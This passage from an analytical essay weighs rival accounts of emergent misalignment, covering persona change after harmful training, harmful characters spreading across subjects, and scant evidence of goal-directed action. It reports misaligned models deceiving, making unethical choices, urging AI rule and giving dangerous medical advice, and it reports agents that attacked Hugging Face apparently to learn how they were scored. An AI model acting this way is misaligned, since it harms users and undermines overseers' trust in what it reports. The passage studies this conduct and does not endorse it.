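After harmful training, the average answers of different characters moved about 70% further apart on Costa and Vicente's measure. This is a harder problem for their account, because characters might be expected to become more alike if the model were losing the ability to distinguish them. They attribute the change to cruder, all-or-nothing characters, which is plausible given the extreme ratings. Still, "collapse" is a strong word for characters that are cruder and less consistent but differ more in their opinions.

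The two accounts are compatible, as Costa and Vicente acknowledge, but the evidence for strengthened personas is better so far. Researchers have increased and decreased misalignment by changing persona features, while Costa and Vicente have only shown that misalignment and cruder characters occur together. They suggest a test in which a model is trained on harmful material but forced to keep its original answers when playing characters. If it still became misaligned, damage to its other characters would not be necessary for misalignment.

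### Speaking, staying in character and acting

A model can speak as a harmful character because someone has asked it to. It can also behave like that character in tasks unrelated to the role. Acting on the character's aims goes further, because the model has to choose steps that would achieve them.

Models routinely speak as harmful characters, though not always convincingly. Grok's posts are a borderline case because nobody at xAI had named a character for it to play, but it could copy the style of the posts it answered.

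Researchers have also seen harmful behaviour spread beyond the task a model was trained on. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that were trained to show a particular character in one subject and tested in others, including health, careers and car maintenance. The character appeared in those subjects too, though an "evil" character appeared more weakly than one that flattered or one that confidently made things up. Emergent misalignment spreads similarly, but it may not involve a single recognizable character.

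There is much less evidence of models acting on a harmful character's aims. Betley and colleagues found that their misaligned models were more willing to deceive and made more unethical choices in a test of social decisions. These were choices in text, and Betley and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as diffuse and "non-goal-directed". A model that tells one user that AI should rule the world and gives another dangerous medical advice is harmful, but it isn't working to put AI in power or to injure the user. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face took many harmful steps, but apparently to understand how they were scored, not because they had taken on a villain's character.

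This kind of risk depends partly on which account of emergent misalignment is right. A model could pursue a dictator's aims for weeks only if its own aims stayed the same throughout. If harmful training makes characters less stable, it should also make long plans harder to carry out, though a single destructive act would still be possible. If it strengthens one coherent character, a capable model might sustain a long plan. The danger could be greater when emergent misalignment follows reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, because developers use that method to train models for long tasks. None of these experiments on harmful characters tested whether a misaligned model, given tools and weeks to work, would direct its actions toward one aim.
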